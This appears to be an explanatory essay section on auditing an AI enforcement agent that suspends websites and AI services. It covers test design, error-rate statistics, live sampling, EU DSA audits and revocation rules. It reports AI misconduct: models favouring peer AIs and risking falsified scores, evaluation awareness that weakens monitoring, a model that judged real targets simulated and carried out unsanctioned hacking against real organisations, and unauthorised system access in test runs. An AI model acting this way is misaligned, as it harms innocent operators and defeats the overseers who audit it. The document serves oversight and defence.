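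The 99% figure is a poor guide to what an enforcement agent would do. It is a maximum, and when other researchers repeated the tests, one model's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The regulator's agent would usually have no history with the medical site's model, so it might be much less likely to protect it. But even a small bias could matter. If the agent rated a violation at 85% when the evidence supported 95%, the rating would fall below the hospital threshold.

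How to correct an agent that is too reluctant to disable AI systems depends on why it is reluctant. An agent with a general aversion to harm might also hesitate to close a fraudulent website run entirely by people. Its training could emphasise the parents and children whom an unlicensed dose checker endangers. An agent that favours AI would need practice on pairs of cases with equally strong evidence, one against an AI service and one against a human-run service. Because an agent might leave a site alone out of timidity or loyalty to other AIs rather than because the evidence is weak, the training also needs cases in which the evidence is strong and the agent acts.

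Some models in the peer-protection tests, especially Claude models, openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. The regulator can tolerate an open refusal much more easily than a falsified score, because after a refusal it can give the case to a person. The trainer could therefore score a refusal as an abstention, worth 0 points, and heavily penalize a false report, because a false report would leave the medical site running with a clean record.

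## Auditing whether the restraint is real

When the agent leaves a lawful site alone in training, its trainer can't tell whether it weighed the evidence or recognised a practice case. An audit tries to find out by checking the agent's decisions on cases it has never seen. A sensible audit starts where mistakes are harmless. Auditors replay past cases, then let the agent make recommendations alongside human investigators. Next they test it on a mix of real violations and deployments known to be compliant, which it should leave alone. Once the agent has the power to act, they investigate a random sample of what it does.

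### Past cases and recommendations

Auditors replay a case by giving the agent the file from a closed investigation as it stood on the day, including that day's copy of the register. They then compare its decision with what investigators eventually established. They can also change one fact at a time. The decision should change if they add a licence in the parent company's name, but not if they swap one hospital's name for another's.

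Replaying old cases has drawbacks. The agent may have seen them in training, so auditors need cases that closed after its training ended. Earlier investigators chose what went into each file, so a replay doesn't show whether the agent would have looked for the right documents itself. Some of the recorded verdicts will also be wrong, because few operators appeal.

In recommendation-only mode, the agent investigates new sites and records what it would do, but cannot act. Investigators examine the same sites without seeing its recommendations. Suppose that out of 2,000 sites, both would suspend 40, the agent alone another 20, and the investigators alone another 10. A second team reviews the 30 disagreements and finds that 14 of the agent's 20 sites are lawful and 8 of the investigators' 10 are violators. If both were right about the 40, the agent's suspensions would have been correct 77% of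 the time (46 of 60) and the investigators' 96% (48 of 50). Suspending hospital services requires 90% certainty, so the agent would not be ready to do it.

The second team should also recheck some of the 40, since the agent and the investigators may have relied on the same faulty register. If the agent made fewer errors of both kinds than the investigators, keeping it powerless would leave more lawful sites closed and more violators running.

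### Innocent systems that look guilty

A test made up of well-documented hospitals would overstate the agent's restraint. Auditors need innocent systems that resemble violators, and the errors described in earlier sections suggest four kinds.

One test case is a licensed system with broken paperwork, such as a hospital system whose licence is under the parent company's former name. Another is a research deployment, perhaps a university's copy of a medical model whose exemption letter is in a professor's email and not in the register. A third is a hijacked account, in which a thief uses a clinic's access key to run an unlicensed model. The agent passes only if it stops the thief and leaves the clinic's own dose checker running. The last is a system framed by a rival, who might send complaints from invented parents and type questions about viruses into the site's chat window. The agent passes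 if it gives little weight to evidence that anyone could fake.

*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes something similar for social media (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would simulate users and watch how a platform's algorithms respond, instead of relying on the company's documents. Its worked example checks whether platforms profile minors to target advertising at them. To test an enforcement agent, auditors would build whole websites, and the hosting company would have to know which ones were fake so that a wrongful suspension hurt nobody.

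Violations are harder to plant, because a site the regulator has authorised is not really in violation. Auditors can rebuild sites from confirmed cases and hide the authorisation from the agent. The best tests use pairs of sites that differ only in the deciding fact, such as whether the site has a valid licence. An agent that suspends both sites in a pair, or spares both, has missed that fact. Pairs can also reveal whether the agent favours services run by other AIs.

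### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent examines 300 innocent systems and acts against none of them. If it wrongly acted in 1% of such cases, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean record less likely, so auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. If the agent makes no errors in n cases, the upper bound on its error rate r is about 3/n. The bound is the value of r at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

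(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives r ≈ 3/n when r is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A 1% rate of wrongful action would still be disastrous at scale. Across a million compliant deployments, it would mean 10,000 wrongful actions. If there were also 1,000 violators and the agent stopped 950 of them, fewer than 9% of its actions would be correct. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of its actions would be wrongful and just over 90% would be correct. But auditors would need about 30,000 innocent cases without an error to establish a bound that low. If each fake website took a day to build, that would be more than a century of work for one person.

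The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and representative. If auditors made 300 cases by changing the names in 10 templates, and the agent treated every version of a template alike, they would have only 10 independent cases, and the bound would be about 26%. A test with 75 cases of each hard kind gives a bound of about 4% for each kind, even if the agent passes all 300.

The error rate on hard cases also overstates the overall rate. If hard cases make up 2% of lawful deployments, and the agent errs on 1% of them but never on easy ones, it would wrongly act against 200 of a million compliant deployments, not the 10,000 that a 1% overall rate would imply. Auditors can therefore test thousands of ordinary sites at low cost, using licences that the licensing office has confirmed, and concentrate on the difficult ones. They should report the two groups separately, because a low average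 could hide a much higher error rate in hard cases, such as hospitals with parent companies.

A developer can also pass the audit by trying repeatedly. If 20 versions of the agent each have a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will handle 300 cases without a mistake. Auditors should use fresh cases for every attempt and publish the failures along with the pass.

### Why an agent that never acts must fail

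An agent that never acts will pass every test of whether it leaves innocent systems alone, so auditors also have to report an agent's recall, the share of violators it catches. If an agent catches 90 of 100 violators in a test, its true recall is probably between 83% and 94%.

Social media companies' own figures show that a single measure can be misleading. In the reports Trujillo and colleagues examined, YouTube gave its automated moderation of users' content an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. Both could be true if only about 1% of the material broke the rules and the system missed nearly all of those violations. YouTube may also have calculated recall differently from other platforms, since its figure is so low. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100%, with a recall of 52%.

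### Sampling live actions

After the agent starts work, auditors keep investigating a random sample of its actions, whether or not the operators appealed. They should draw the sample from the hosting companies' records as well as the agent's log, because the log might be incomplete.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic used AI to search roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that had not been searched, partly because the search did not start with a complete list. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents of similar or worse severity.

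Auditors must also sample the sites the agent left alone, which is much harder. In the earlier example of a detector that examined a million deployments, 949,100 raised no alarm, and 50 of those were violators. Auditors would have to investigate about 19,000 of them at random to expect to find one violator. They can do better by oversampling sites that users complained about or that came close to the threshold, but they then have to correct for the oversampling when they estimate the total number of misses.

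### When the agent suspects a test

All the stages before live sampling depend on the agent behaving in a test as it would at work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, now finds this harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

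That figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. It would also be more informative alongside a figure for ordinary use. If an enforcement agent also suspected a test in 96% of its real cases, its test results might be a fair guide to its work. If it suspected a test in only 5% of them, the results would mostly show how it behaves under a suspicion it rarely has in real work.

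Anthropic had a judge model examine readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and score how far awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found such an influence in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, but complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

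An agent might be careful only when it thinks someone is watching, but it can also do harm if it mistakes a real situation for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

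Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were more pronounced in Mythos 5. An enforcement agent with this habit might shut down a real hospital's dose checker because it had decided that the hospital was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated. Auditors should likewise count a wrongful suspension in a test as a failure, whatever the agent believed.

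Auditors can make the tests more realistic by building them from real files and sending them through the agent's ordinary queue, a few at a time. They can then ask another copy of the agent to sort test cases from live ones. If it is right 80% of the time when half the cases are tests, the tests contain clues that the auditors need to remove. If it does no better than chance, the tests are probably realistic enough for that version, though a later version may notice clues that this one missed.

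Auditors can also measure how much the agent's behavior depends on knowing it is being tested by running the same cases with and without a note saying that they are tests. If it wrongly suspended 1 of 300 innocent sites with the note and 12 without it, much of its restraint would depend on that knowledge. A small difference would be less informative, because the agent might suspect a test either way.

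Audits of live decisions avoid the problem of fake cases, but the agent may already have done harm by the time they take place. An agent that knows auditors check one in ten suspensions might also try to guess which ones, so auditors should choose them at random after the agent has acted.

### Comparing the agent's reasons with the file

Auditors can also compare the agent's stated reasons with the evidence on file. If the agent writes that it searched the register under six company names, the log should contain six searches. If it writes that no exemption applied, auditors can check whether it opened the list of exemptions. They can do this for each of the five findings behind a suspension. A program could compare the claims with the log in every case, leaving auditors to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

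This catches invented evidence and bad inferences, like the ones Mythos 5 used to decide that its targets were simulated. It misses an agent that writes an acceptable reason for a decision it made on other grounds. For example, an agent might spare a site because it suspected a test, but cite a real gap in the evidence. Replaying the case with that gap filled would help expose this, since the agent should change its decision if the gap was its real reason.

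However, auditors shouldn't rely too heavily on what a model writes about its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

### Who audits, and what they publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Very small companies are generally exempt. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

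Critics say both duties fall short. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that platforms mostly publish counts, which don't show how often their decisions are wrong. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter, and successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta wrongly removed more posts, but the number of appeals doesn't show how many. Davy wants platforms to have people judge samples of their decisions and to publish precision (the share of actions that were correct) and recall. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked it for these measures.

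The standard reporting templates that took effect in July 2025 include precision and recall for automated systems. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, as the rules require, and that Pinterest gave no breakdown. The platforms also calculated the figures themselves. Excluding advertisements, YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the public database contained about 170,000. The Commission and the platforms were still discussing inconsistencies between the reports and the database in early December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

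In the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments and whether the paperwork met the law's formal requirements, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Solarova and colleagues, who compared four of the first audit reports, note that the Act sets no threshold for how much evidence an auditor needs. YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion, writing that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how it separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. TikTok's auditors reached a negative conclusion and admitted that they could not get enough evidence about changes to its recommendation systems. This can reward auditors for disclosing less. Four public reports are a small sample, though, and the confidential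 versions may contain more detail.

Platforms pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, but the auditors have not been especially lenient. In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 platforms and search engines received negative opinions, according to the magazine Compact. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The more serious problem for an enforcement agent is that such audits measure procedures, so an agency could do well on them even if its agent disabled the wrong systems.

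Auditors also need access to evidence and the freedom to publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose these terms and state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. They expect different terms in future. Readers have to trust that a company with a veto has never used it.

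The auditors of a regulator's agent should answer to the legislature or a court, not to the regulator. They should choose their own cases, have direct access to the agent's logs and hosting companies' records, and publish without the regulator's permission. For every class of service, their reports should give the number of actions, the estimated shares of wrongful actions and misses, and the uncertainty in each estimate. The auditors should keep their test cases secret, because both the agent's developer and violators could learn from them.

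### When the agent should lose its authority

Officials should decide in advance which results will stop the agent from acting, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. They can base this limit on the action threshold, which is 90% for suspending a hospital site.

One workable rule is to withdraw the agent's power over hospital sites if at least 10 of 100 randomly chosen suspensions were wrongful. An agent that is right 95% of the time would break this rule by bad luck in about 3% of such samples, while one that is right 85% of the time would break it in about 94%. Pauses of ordinary websites need a much looser limit, because the threshold for those was only 5.3%.

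The agent should be suspended after a single serious failure, such as falsifying a record, acting outside its mandate, deleting a model without approval, or acting against a real site because it believed the site was simulated. Falsifying a record is especially serious because auditors rely on the records to find every other kind of mistake. A single ordinary error should not be enough, because a violator could then get the agent switched off by framing an innocent site so that the agent wrongly suspended it. A high miss rate is a reason to retrain the agent and send more cases to investigators, but it doesn't usually require an emergency stop.

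An agent that loses its authority can return to recommendation-only mode instead of being switched off, with investigators approving each action and taking the most dangerous cases first. This would give violators some time, so the regulator needs enough trained staff to take over. If the fault affects only one class of service, the agent can keep its authority over the others, provided auditors have checked that they are unaffected.

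AISI set itself conditions of this kind after the July incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designed them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced at the start of October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions, but a regulator under pressure to catch violators should leave that decision to the auditors.

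To regain its authority, the agent should pass new tests that concentrate on the kind of case it got wrong. If it closed hospitals with parent companies, 300 new cases of that kind without an error would bring the upper bound on its error rate for that group below 1%. The agent should also be retested before it regains authority after any substantial change to the model, its instructions or its data sources, because the old results come from an agent that is no longer in use.
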